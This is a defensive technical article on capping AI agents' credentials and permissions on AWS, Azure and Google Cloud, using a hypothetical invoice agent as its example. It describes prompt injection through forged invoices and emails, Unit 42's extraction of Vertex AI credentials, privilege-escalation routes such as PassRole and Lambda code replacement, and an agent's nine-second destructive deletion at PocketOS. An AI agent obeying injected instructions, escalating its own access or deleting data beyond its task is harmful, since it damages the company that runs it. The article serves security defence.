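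A broker goes further by using the secret on behalf of both the agent and its tools. AWS's *Authenticate with Private Key JWT using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes one form of this. A company registers a public key with an outside identity provider and keeps the matching private key in AWS's Key Management Service, so no program that the model can influence has to hold it. When the agent needs to log in, AgentCore has the key service sign a statement of identity, and the provider verifies it with the public key.

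After the login, however, the provider issues an access token. AgentCore keeps these tokens in a vault, separated by agent and by user. While a user's token remains valid, the agent can retrieve it without asking the user to sign in again. An attacker could then steal the token from the agent, although it is less valuable to an attacker than the private key. A broker that sends or signs each request itself avoids this risk, because the agent receives only the result.

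| Where the credential is kept | Can a hijacked agent with a shell copy it? | Can the agent misuse it without copying it? |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | Usually | Yes |
| In a separate tool process | Only if a tool reveals it or the isolation fails | Yes, through the tool |
| With a broker that signs requests | Only if the broker reveals it or its isolation fails | Yes, for any request the broker accepts |

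Delinea sells a platform that supplies credentials to agents' connections without exposing them to the agents. In the company's announcement (Delinea, 2026), chief executive Art Gilliland said that an agent could still wreck a production system even if its credentials were handled perfectly, because the problem is "authorized access doing unauthorized things". The remark promotes Delinea's product, which also checks each action, but it is correct. A broker that checks only the agent's identity will sign a £10,000 draft just as it would a £400 one. A broker that serves all four agents is also a valuable target, because whoever controls it can use all four agents' credentials.

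A separate tool process with temporary credentials seems sufficient for the invoice agent, since the agent doesn't need a shell. A broker is more useful for services that accept only long-lived keys, since a stolen copy would keep working until someone replaced the key.

### Identities that an agent gets by default

A coding agent on a developer's laptop takes its credentials from the laptop's settings. According to AWS, developers often let it use their administrator login, a shared development role or even a production role. Companies made these roles broad because they expected a person to think before deleting anything. The agent can make thousands of requests in seconds without that judgement.

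AWS offers a partial solution for agents that use its own MCP servers. It marks every request made through them, and the caller cannot forge the mark. A policy can then let a developer delete files but deny the same deletion when the request has the mark. But coding agents such as Claude Code and Kiro also have a shell. If the agent runs a delete command there, the request goes straight to AWS under the developer's credentials, without the mark, so the policy does not block it. The log entry names the developer's role and does not show that an agent made the request.

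Companies can run their own MCP servers and have them add session tags that identify the agent, but shell commands also bypass these servers. Removing the shell prevents this, but it also removes much of what makes a coding agent useful, such as running tests. It is better to create a narrow role for the agent, with a permissions boundary that limits what the role can ever do. Putting the boundary on the developer's own role would restrict the developer as well.

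The agent also must not have access to the developer's login. If a file on the laptop contains both the agent's limited login and an administrator login, the agent can select the administrator one with a shell command. It would be safer to run the agent in a container or on a separate machine that has only the limited login.

Cloud platforms can also give an agent an identity that nobody at the company chose. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, disclosed a case in Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running agents (The Hacker News, 2026). Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an agent that the researchers built and deployed in a controlled environment. By default, the platform connected it to a "service agent", Google's name for a service account (an identity for a program) that Google manages.

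The researchers used their agent to extract the service agent's credentials, which let them read all the Cloud Storage data in the customer's project, as well as restricted software images and deployment files in projects that Google runs. Google creates one service agent per product in each project, so several agents in one project would presumably share it. If the hypothetical company ran its four production agents in one Google Cloud project and kept their data in Cloud Storage, each agent could expose all four datastores. Running each agent in a separate project would limit the exposure to that agent's own datastore.

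The credentials also had broad OAuth scopes, which limit the Google services a token can be used with. The scopes could have allowed access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but that access also requires an IAM permission that Google does not grant by default. Unit 42 still criticised the scopes because customers could not edit them. If someone granted the missing permission by mistake, customers would not have narrower scopes to block the access.

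Unit 42's researchers put the malicious tool into the agent themselves. A real attacker would first have to get such code deployed, or take over an agent that could read its own credentials. After the research, Google revised its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses. It advised customers to replace the default identity with their own service account and give it only the permissions the agent needs. Google also confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from changing its production images. It has since changed the deployment process, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default permissions, so customers are left to limit their agents' permissions themselves.

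### What expiry protects against

A stolen temporary credential stops working when it expires. AWS sessions can last from 15 minutes up to a maximum that the company sets for each role, between 1 and 12 hours. When one role assumes another, as in the invoice agent's case, the limit is one hour.

A stolen long-lived key could work for months. The *2026 SANS ITDR Report*, a survey on detecting attacks on identities, found that 92% of organisations failed to replace the credentials of programs and other non-human identities every 90 days. A 90-day key gives a thief 2,160 times as long as a one-hour session.

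Expiry does much less against an agent that misuses its own credential. A coding agent at the company PocketOS completed a deletion in 9 seconds, while the shortest session that AWS advises lasts 15 minutes. When a session ends, the agent's program can request another, so a hijacked agent keeps its access for as long as it runs. A role without permission to delete would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but shorter sessions would not have.

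Short sessions also make some failures more likely. If the invoice agent's credential expires halfway through a batch and the program fails to renew it, only some invoices will have drafts. In a survey by 1Password, which sells password and access management, 38% of respondents had experienced disruptions, outages or delays because of problems with non-human credentials, such as expiry or revocation. Requesting a new session for each invoice reduces this risk, since processing one invoice should take far less than 15 minutes. It also lets the program tag each session with the right supplier.

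### How common standing access is

Many companies still give agents access that does not end with the task. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports that 40% of developers surveyed by 1Password gave agents persistent access to systems or credentials. The survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees at US firms with at least 250 employees. Half worked in development or engineering, so the 40% represents about 200 people. 1Password has a commercial interest in the result because, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, it is building a credential broker that ties each credential to an agent and to the person who authorised it.

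On 29 September, Delinea (2026) published a larger survey of 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Help Net Security reports that 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. Only 36% could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. In Delinea's March survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers (Delinea, 2026), 59% said they lacked viable alternatives to standing privileged access for agents and other non-human identities.

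These percentages cannot be compared directly because they measure different things. A company without automatic removal may still remove access by hand, and another may lack an alternative for one old database but use temporary credentials everywhere else. Both sponsors sell remedies for the problem they asked about, and the answers depend on how well respondents knew their own systems. The general conclusion that standing access is common is safer than any single figure.

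Temporary credentials do not ensure that someone is responsible for each agent. Delinea (2026) also surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK. It reports that "a sizable share" of the organisations using AI had agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them left, but gives no number. If the engineer who set up the invoice agent leaves, its program will keep requesting a new session for every invoice. The company should record a named owner for each workload identity, and transfer or disable the identity when that person leaves.

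## Writing the policies that cap an agent's permissions

Even with a session that expires after 15 minutes, the invoice agent can do everything its policies allow during that time. On AWS, six main kinds of policy can apply to a request. Two grant permissions and four only restrict them. The agent's effective permissions are what it can do after AWS combines every policy that applies.

| Policy | What it covers | Can it grant access? |
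|---|---|---|
| Identity-based policy | One role or user | Yes |
| Resource-based policy | One resource, such as a storage bucket | Yes |
| Service control policy (SCP) | The principals in one or more accounts | No |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | The resources in one or more accounts | No |
| Permissions boundary | One role or user | No |
| Session policy | One session | No |

AWS suggests that a central team write the SCPs, RCPs and permissions boundaries, while developers write the policies for their own applications and resources. The program that requests a session supplies the session policy. With this division, the central team's limits still cap the invoice agent's permissions if a developer makes its role too broad.

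### How AWS decides

Each policy consists of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes only under certain conditions. For a request within one account, AWS (2025) gives this procedure:

1. AWS looks through all the policies for a statement that denies the request. If it finds one, it refuses the request, whatever the other policies allow.
2. The RCPs must allow the request. AWS attaches an RCP that allows everything, and nobody can detach it, so in practice RCPs restrict access only through their denials.
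3. The SCPs must allow the request.
4. AWS checks any policy on the resource. For most resources, a grant here can replace a grant in step 5.
5. The role's identity-based policies must allow the request.
6. The permissions boundary must allow it, if the role has one.
7. The session policy must allow it, if the program supplied one.

A refusal in step 1 is an explicit denial, because a statement forbids the request. Refusals in later steps are implicit denials, which occur when nothing allows the request. Some resource policies can override an implicit denial, but none can override an explicit one.

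AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes these rules as unions and intersections of sets. Let I be the requests that the role's identity-based policies allow. Let B, T, S and C be the requests that the boundary, session policy, SCPs and RCPs allow, and let D be everything that any policy explicitly denies. If the resource has no policy of its own, then:

effective permissions = (I ∩ B ∩ T ∩ S ∩ C) − D

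The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in both sets remain. If a role has no boundary or a session has no policy, the corresponding letter is omitted. An engineer who widens the agent's role after an access error makes I larger, but the agent gains only the permissions that B, T, S and C also allow.

### When the resource has its own policy

Suppose that the invoices are in a bucket, a container for files in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. If the bucket's policy grants the agent's role a set of requests R, the formula becomes:

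effective permissions = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ T ∩ S ∩ C) − D

The symbol ∪ combines two sets, so someone can give the agent a new permission by editing the bucket's policy. A review of the agent's role would miss that change. The boundary and session policy still limit what the agent gains.

They lose much of that effect if the bucket's policy names a particular session, such as "invoice-run-8841", instead of the role. Implicit denials in the boundary and session policy do not limit a grant made directly to a session. The same is true if the policy admits every principal and then uses a condition to select the agent's role. If Q is the set of requests granted in either way, then:

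effective permissions = ((((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ T) ∪ Q) ∩ S ∩ C) − D

Session names are a poor basis for granting access, because the program that assumes the role chooses the session's name. Any other program that can assume the role could choose the same name and receive the same access.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives a similar example, in which a user's boundary does not mention AWS Secrets Manager. The user can still read a secret if the secret's own policy grants him access. A logs bucket's policy cannot give him access in the same way, because his boundary explicitly denies access to that bucket. The central team should therefore explicitly deny the actions it most needs to prevent, instead of just leaving them out of the list of allowed actions.

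Role trust policies and encryption key policies are exceptions. They must explicitly allow access themselves, so a broad identity-based policy is not enough to assume a role or use a key.

If the bucket is in another account, AWS makes two decisions, one for each account, and both must allow the request. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* says the agent needs a grant from its own account as well as one from the bucket's policy:

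effective permissions = ((I ∩ B ∩ T ∩ S) ∩ (R ∩ C)) − D

Here S comes from the agent's account and C from the bucket's account. In AWS's example, a developer's role allows every operation on the files in another account's bucket, including deletion. The bucket's policy lets the role read and write files but does not mention deletion, so the developer cannot delete them. This lets the owner of the data set a limit without controlling the developer's role.

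### The invoice agent's policies

At the end of each month, the hypothetical company's invoice agent also prepares a report on the invoices received. Suppose that an engineer has given its role four permissions on the whole bucket: read, list, write and delete. In S3's terms, these statements do that:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:DeleteObject"],
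  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/*"
},
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices"
}
```

The central team has attached a permissions boundary that leaves out deletion:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject", "s3:ListBucket"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The report for September 2026 needs only September's files, which have names starting with "2026-09/". The agent's program supplies this session policy when it assumes the role:

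```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices/2026-09/*"
},
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-invoices",
  "Condition": {"StringLike": {"s3:prefix": "2026-09/*"}}
}
```

The second statement needs a condition because S3 treats listing as an action on the bucket, not on the files inside it. Without the condition, the agent could see the names of every month's files, which might include suppliers' names.

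If the bucket holds 12 months of invoices, the role allows 4 × 12 = 48 combinations of action and month. The boundary reduces them to 36, and the session policy leaves two.

| Policies in force | Read | List | Write | Delete | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, boundary and session policy | September | September | None | None | 2 |
| Role and boundary | All months | All months | All months | None | 36 |
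| Role and session policy | September | September | None | None | 2 |
| Role only | All months | All months | All months | All months | 48 |
| Boundary and session policy | None | None | None | None | 0 |

Removing the boundary changes nothing while the session policy is in place. The boundary matters when the program fails to attach the session policy, or when a hijacked agent with a shell assumes the role without one. In those cases, the boundary stops the agent from deleting the invoices, but the agent can still read and overwrite every month's files. A company that worries about overwriting should keep old versions of its files or remove the role's write access to the bucket, which the agent doesn't need.

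The last row is for a bucket with no policy of its own. Boundaries and session policies don't grant any permissions, so an agent with only those two has no access.

The session policy does not mention the payments table, so the agent cannot draft a payment in this session, though it does in others. The full boundary would have to allow writes to that table, or the agent could never draft a payment.

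### Limits for many accounts

A permissions boundary limits one role, and someone has to attach it to that role. An SCP covers every user and role in the accounts below where the central team attaches it, including each account's root user. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that every level above an account must allow an action for anyone in the account to take it. If one level does not, an administrator inside the account cannot restore the permission, even with a policy that allows everything.

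The central team can write SCPs as a deny list or an allow list. AWS gives every company a default SCP that allows everything. A deny list keeps that SCP and adds prohibitions, while an allow list replaces it with one that allows only the listed actions. If the team removes the default without replacing it, every request from the member accounts fails.

An allow list seems better for accounts that contain only agents with known jobs. Under a deny list, an over-broad role could use any new service AWS launches until someone adds that service to the list. In September 2025, AWS (2025) began accepting conditions and individual resources in the allow statements of SCPs, so an allow list can now name a particular bucket. But AWS still describes SCPs as broad guardrails, and a central team would not want to edit one every month when the agent moves on to new files, so the restriction to the current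 month's files belongs in the session policy.

SCPs do not restrict outsiders. Suppose someone edits the invoice bucket's policy to admit a role in a stranger's account. The stranger's role is not one of the company's principals, so the company's SCPs have no effect on it. An RCP on the bucket's account does apply, because it limits access to the company's resources regardless of who makes the request. This one refuses requests from principals outside the company's AWS organization:

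```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-example"},
    "BoolIfExists": {"aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false"}
  }
}
```

The last condition exempts AWS's own services, which may need access to the bucket, for example to deliver logs. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists 25 services that support RCPs, including S3 and DynamoDB, a database service that could hold the payments table. For services not on the list, the company has to rely on each resource's own policy and on network controls.

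SCPs and RCPs don't restrict the management account or service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer. If someone in the management account turns SCPs off, AWS detaches all of them. Turning them back on restores only the default policy, which allows everything, so an administrator must reattach the others by hand.

### Permissions that lead to more permissions

A role with a short list of permissions can still be dangerous if one of them lets the agent obtain others. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) catalogues the known ways of doing this on AWS. The simplest is for the agent to edit its own policy. It can also take over another identity, for instance by creating a new access key for another user.

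Other routes depend on services that run code. When a developer creates a small program in Lambda, AWS's service for running code on demand, the developer names a role for it to use. AWS allows this only if the developer has a permission called PassRole. An agent that can create Lambda programs and pass any role could give its program an administrator's role, and the code would then do what the agent cannot do directly. AWS recommends against granting PassRole for all roles in most cases. A safer statement names one role and the service that may receive it:

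```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/invoice-report",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"iam:PassedToService": "lambda.amazonaws.com"}
  }
}
```

An agent may not need PassRole to use a powerful role if it can replace the code of an existing program that already has one, as a deployment role often can. Datadog Security Labs notes that this attack works only if such a program exists and something runs it. Reviewers therefore cannot judge how dangerous the permission to replace code is from the agent's policy alone.

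Unit 42 found a similar weakness in the starter toolkit for AgentCore. When a developer let the toolkit create an agent's role, the role had permissions across the whole account. A hijacked agent could read other agents' memories and run code in interpreters whose own roles might be more powerful than the agent's. AWS responded that companies should never use these roles in production and added a warning to its documentation.

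The invoice agent needs no permission to manage identities, but a coding agent that deploys other agents may need some. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* includes a policy that lets developers who use the toolkit create roles with "BedrockAgentCore" in the name, attach policies to those roles and pass roles whose names start with "AmazonBedrockAgentCore". The name rules limit which roles a developer can change but not which permissions the developer can give them. If a coding agent had this policy, it could attach an administrator's policy to a role with a suitable name and run code under that role.

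A permissions boundary can close this gap. In AWS's documentation on boundaries, an administrator called María lets a colleague, Zhang, create users. Her policy accepts a new user only if Zhang attaches a boundary that she has written. It also stops him from removing boundaries or editing the policies that define them. When Zhang forgets the boundary, AWS refuses to create the user. A company can apply the same rules to roles by adding this condition to a coding agent's permission to create them and change their policies:

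```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "iam:PermissionsBoundary": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary"
  }
}
```

The boundary for new roles should allow no more than the company would trust the agent to do itself. In AWS's example, Zhang cannot use S3, but he can create a user who can, and AWS points out that María is in effect trusting him with S3. Her policy also lets him reset passwords and create access keys for any user except her. If the account had another administrator, Zhang could take over that person's identity, so this part of the example is unsuitable for an agent.

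An SCP adds protection from outside the account, where a local administrator cannot remove it. If the company puts all agent roles under the path "agents", this SCP stops them from using IAM and from replacing the code of Lambda programs:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": ["iam:*", "lambda:UpdateFunctionCode"],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "ArnLike": {"aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::*:role/agents/*"}
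  }
}
```

The denied IAM actions include PassRole. A coding agent that must create roles would need an exception, limited by the permissions boundary. The SCP also doesn't restrict an agent running under a developer's login, because the developer's role has a different path.

Even a careful team will probably miss some routes. A researcher documented 21 in 2018, and the Datadog catalogue had 65 by December 2025. Datadog Security Labs found that 27 of those 65 (42%) were not detected by any open-source tool it evaluated. Datadog sells security software, but anyone can check its public catalogue. A team that gives an agent only the actions it needs will avoid most of these routes without knowing about them, whereas a team that relies on a deny list has to update it whenever someone discovers a new route.

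### Conditions on a request

A condition makes a statement apply only in certain circumstances. It can refer to where a request comes from, which resource it concerns or which organization the caller belongs to.

| Condition | Use for the invoice agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Region (aws:RequestedRegion) | Refuse requests to AWS regions the company does not use | Any misuse in a permitted region |
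| Source network (aws:SourceVpc) | Refuse requests from outside the company's private network | Requests from the agent's own machine |
| Resource tag (aws:ResourceTag) | Allow only resources labelled for agents | Resources with the wrong label |
| Caller's organization (aws:PrincipalOrgID) | Keep outside principals away from the company's files | Over-permissioned roles inside the company |
| Resource's organization (aws:ResourceOrgID) | Stop the agent from copying invoices into a stranger's bucket | Leaks that do not go through an AWS service |

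The source network condition mainly protects against stolen credentials. A thief who uses the invoice agent's credential from a laptop fails the check, but a hijacked agent passes it because it is already in the right network. Region conditions help against both, since neither can start machines in a region that nobody at the company watches. Region conditions need exceptions for global services such as IAM, which AWS runs from a single region.

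Tag conditions work only if the agent can't change the tags. An agent that can change a table's tags can tag the payroll table as one for agents and then read it. The central team should deny agents permission to change any tag that a policy relies on.

When a request lacks the information that a condition tests, an ordinary "equals" test fails, so an allow statement that uses it grants nothing, while a "not equals" test succeeds, so a denial that uses it applies. For example, AWS publishes a sample policy that denies requests to its container service, EKS, unless they come through the MCP server for EKS. A developer's direct request carries no MCP server's name, so the policy blocks that too. The company may want this, but an engineer who copied the sample to control only agents would not expect it.

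Companies could once block AWS's MCP server by denying actions such as "aws-mcp:InvokeMcp". Those denials no longer have any effect, and companies now have to use newer conditions that identify requests made through the server. AWS still accepts policies that contain the old denials, so someone reading one could believe that it blocks the agent.

### Writing a policy from logs

A team can learn which permissions an agent needs by observing it run, and AWS recommends IAM Access Analyzer for this. The team first gives the agent a fairly broad role in the evaluation account and runs it on typical invoices. Access Analyzer then drafts a policy from the requests recorded in CloudTrail. An engineer narrows the resources it covers, removes anything suspicious and runs the agent again under the new policy before using it in production.

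This works well for ordinary software, because the same code tends to make the same requests, and for the invoice agent's routine work. But it fails when a later task needs an action that the log does not contain. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 is a credit note, for which the agent must read a second table. If the team logs 900 invoices, and credit notes turn up at random, the chance of seeing none is 0.999⁹⁰⁰, about 41%. In that case, the generated policy would block the agent from reading the second table when the first credit note arrives in production.

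A longer log may not help much with a general-purpose agent, because past requests don't determine what a new task will need. Someone who has only asked an agent to summarise documents can ask it tomorrow to compare two databases. A refusal does little harm if a person investigates it before adding permissions to the role.

A policy generated from logs can also be too broad. If the invoice agent lists every bucket in the account while looking for a missing file, the generated policy may allow that action. It may also allow actions that an attacker induced during the logging period, because they would look the same in the log. Somebody who understands the agent's job has to review the actions Access Analyzer reports and decide which ones the agent should have taken.

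A safer method is to write the first policy from the job description and use the log to remove permissions. If the agent has not used its permission to delete files in three months, the team has reason to question it. Access Analyzer also reports unused permissions. An unused permission may still be needed, though. For example, the permission to restore a backup may go unused for years.

### Proving what a policy allows

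A team can test a policy by sending sample requests, but this checks only the requests someone thought of. To check every possible request, a team can use automated reasoning, in which a program translates the policy into a logical formula and searches for a request that would break a given rule. If the program proves that no such request exists, the policy obeys the rule.

Access Analyzer's custom policy checks compare a policy with rules that a company chooses, and AWS has made them available in a developer's code editor. Suppose the company's rule is that a new policy for the invoice agent may allow only what a reference policy allows. Access Analyzer looks for a request that the new policy allows and the reference policy doesn't. If there is no such request, the new policy grants no extra access.

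Suppose the reference policy lets the agent read, write and list files, and an engineer shortens it by replacing "s3:GetObject" and "s3:PutObject" with "s3:*Object". The asterisk matches any text, so the new policy also allows "s3:DeleteObject". Ordinary tests would pass, because the agent normally deletes nothing. The reasoning program would detect that the new policy allows a deletion that the old one did not.

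The proof covers only the policies given to the program, so a role's policy might pass the check even though the bucket's policy grants deletion directly to a session. The proof also doesn't check whether the company's rule is adequate. If the reference policy was already too broad, the program confirms only that the new one is no broader. A rule that forbids certain dangerous actions has the same weakness as a deny list, because somebody must know which actions to include.

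The program also cannot determine what an action will achieve. Permission to replace a Lambda function's code does not refer to the payments table, even if that function can approve payments. To catch this, the team needs a rule about the code as well as one about the table.

None of these policies checks whether a permitted payment draft is correct. If the table is in DynamoDB, policy conditions can restrict which fields the agent writes, but they do not compare the amount with the invoice.

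### Azure and Google Cloud equivalents

Azure and Google Cloud have some of the same controls, but they divide them differently.

| AWS | Closest equivalent on Google Cloud | Closest equivalent on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| SCP | Deny policy on an organization, folder or project | Azure Policy, for changes to resources |
| Permissions boundary | Principal access boundary, which limits resources rather than actions | Conditions on a role assignment, for some services |
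| Session policy | Credential access boundary, for Cloud Storage | User delegation signature, for storage |

Google Cloud's deny policies can also distinguish between an agent's tools. *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives a policy that blocks every MCP tool without a read-only label. A tool with no label is treated as able to write, so forgetting the label blocks the tool. The policy still depends on correct labels. It governs only calls to MCP tools and cannot control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organises Google Cloud's projects and folders.

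On Azure, an identity's permissions are generally the sum of its role assignments. Deny assignments override role assignments, but administrators cannot create them directly as they can an SCP. Azure Policy can block requests to create or change a resource, and in some cases to delete one, but it does not stop an agent from reading data that its role allows it to read. Administrators can also put conditions on who may assign roles, which helps stop an agent from giving itself a more powerful one.

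The hypothetical company could therefore stop its invoice agent from deleting files on any of the three clouds, but it could not reuse its AWS policies on the other two. On Azure, it would depend more on giving the agent a narrow role from the start, because Azure has fewer ways to cap a broad one.

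## Limiting each tool call to the task

Account policies cannot stop a hijacked invoice agent from misusing the permissions it needs. If a hidden instruction in a £400 invoice makes the agent draft the payment to an attacker's bank account, AWS accepts the draft because the agent is allowed to write drafts.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as the difference between an operator, which is a tool such as "transfer", and an operation, which is the tool with its arguments, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". An OAuth permission covers the operator, so a user who wants to send Bob $100 has to let the agent send any amount to anyone. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer permissions cannot close the gap, because amounts and recipients combine in too many ways and some values are unknown until the task is under way. For example, nobody could write the amount for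 "transfer a quarter of my balance" into a permission beforehand.

### What a tool gateway checks

A tool gateway is a service between the agent and its tools. It checks each of the agent's requests against a policy and, if the policy permits the request, calls the tool with a credential that the agent doesn't have. The company must also remove the agent's own permission to write to the payments table. Otherwise a hijacked agent with a shell could bypass the gateway.

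A gateway can take into account more than IAM does. Surapani and colleagues include the chain of principals behind a call, its arguments, the authority delegated for the task, and evidence of where the content that prompted the call came from. The hypothetical company could write this rule in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
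  action == Action::"draft_payment",
  resource == Table::"draft-payments"
)
when {
  context.startedBy == Service::"invoice-intake" &&
  context.task.kind == "process_invoice" &&
  context.task.draftsWritten == 0 &&
  context.args.supplier == context.task.supplier &&
  context.args.bankAccount == context.registeredAccount &&
  context.args.amountPence <= 500000
};
```

The first part of the rule names the agent, the tool and the table. The conditions then check who started the task, what the task is and which arguments the agent supplied. Here an intake program starts each task when an invoice arrives. For an agent that serves many employees, the condition on who started the task would check the user instead. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits.

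The conditions are only as reliable as the values the gateway compares. As with session tags, the intake program should fill in the task's supplier number from the folder where the invoice arrived. The gateway should take the bank account from the finance department's own list. If it took the account from a forged invoice, it would compare the attacker's account with itself, and the check would pass.

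For a £400 invoice from supplier 1042, the rule gives these results:

| Call from the agent | Decision |
|---|---|
| £400 to supplier 1042's registered account | Permit |
| £400 to a different account named in the invoice | Refuse |
| £400 to supplier 2077 | Refuse |
| A second draft for the same invoice | Refuse |
| £4,900 to supplier 1042's registered account | Permit |

The £4,900 draft passes because the £5,000 limit has to cover the company's largest normal invoices. If the company has a purchase order, the gateway could compare its amount with the draft's. Without an independent record of what the company owes, a rule can only check that the amount is plausible.

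Cedar evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of earlier ones, so the gateway has to count the drafts itself. If the gateway checks two simultaneous calls before updating the count, both will pass. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee of Bounded Agents, a research design that tracks a session's history and budget, also assumes that the system decides on calls one at a time. Limits across many tasks are even harder to enforce. If hostile suppliers inflate 100 invoices to £4,900 each, the drafts total £490,000, although each one complies with the rule. Surapani and colleagues list limiting combined effects among the main unresolved problems in agent authorization.

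### Where the policy comes from

Unlike the invoice agent, an assistant that both books travel and reconciles accounts needs different rules for each request. Researchers have proposed various ways to obtain these rules.

According to Zhou and Zhang, MiniScope selects permissions that cover the steps in a plan and keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. Its precision depends on the permissions available. If a calendar service has a single permission for reading and deleting, an agent that only plans to read will also be allowed to delete. AgenTRIM restricts the tools that an agent can see at each step, as Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* With this kind of filter, the invoice agent could not call a payment tool while it was reading a file.

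In Progent, a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them during the work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rules to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent blocks the agent's attempt to do so because no rule allows it to send email.

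The model that revises the policy also receives the hostile email, which could lead it to add permission to send. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, which compares the old and new rules much as Access Analyzer compares two AWS policies. A change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately. A change that adds permissions needs approval. The operator can send these changes to a person, refuse them all or approve them all, though approving them all would give up most of the protection. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data that agents read, only 6% of updates needed approval.

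*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could loosen Progent's policy during an update. The approval step addresses this if the approver recognises that sending email is not part of the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably legitimate, but people who nearly always approve may not examine the rare request they should refuse.

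PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues built, has the services that receive the calls work out the policy. Suppose a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The authorization then works in four steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. Chase's own language model translates the task into simple code. An ordinary program extracts the one call that Chase should expect, which is a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance if the balance exceeds $1,000.
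3. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs it, so the agent cannot alter the figure.
4. Chase calculates that the payment should be $300 and compares this with the agent's call.

If the agent requests $301, or sends the money to someone called John, Chase asks the user whether to allow it.

This protection works only if the task is clear, the user has reviewed it, and the service's model translates it correctly. Every participating service must also run such a model and see the text of the task. The invoice agent gets the amount from a document, and PAuth treats a value that a language model reads from a file as unpredictable, so no amount can match. A person would have to confirm every draft, which would largely duplicate the finance department's approval.

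*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which doesn't need a separate policy for each task. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program. The operator labels each tool, agent and database, for instance by how sensitive its actions are and whether its contents are trustworthy. SEAgent records how information moves between them and checks each path against its rules. One rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive writes that follow a read of unfiltered outside data. Unlike Cedar and Progent, SEAgent allows an action when no rule matches.

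SEAgent's rule against sensitive writes would probably block every payment the invoice agent tried to draft, because an invoice is unfiltered outside data and a draft payment is a sensitive write. The company could label invoices as trusted, but then the rule would no longer protect it from a hostile invoice. Ji and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when SEAgent blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had read Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent those refusals but also let a vandalised article influence the agent's later actions.

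### Attack success and lost work

| Design and benchmark | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Developers report that usefulness held up |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Developers report that usefulness held up |
| PAuth, AuthBench | OAuth permits any call that changes only the arguments | 0 of 634 hostile calls | Accepted 100 of 100 tasks |
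| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0% | Tested on a different benchmark |

Agent Security Bench (ASB) is another collection of attacks on agents. The hostile calls in AuthBench, Sharma and colleagues' extension of AgentDojo, change amounts or recipients, substitute tools, or skip conditions such as the $1,000 minimum. In PAuth's results, a blocked call is one where the service asks the user, so the protection also depends on the user's answer. PAuth does reduce the number of questions, because a user who wanted equal security without it would have had to check every call, and 44 of the 100 legitimate tasks needed at least three tool calls.

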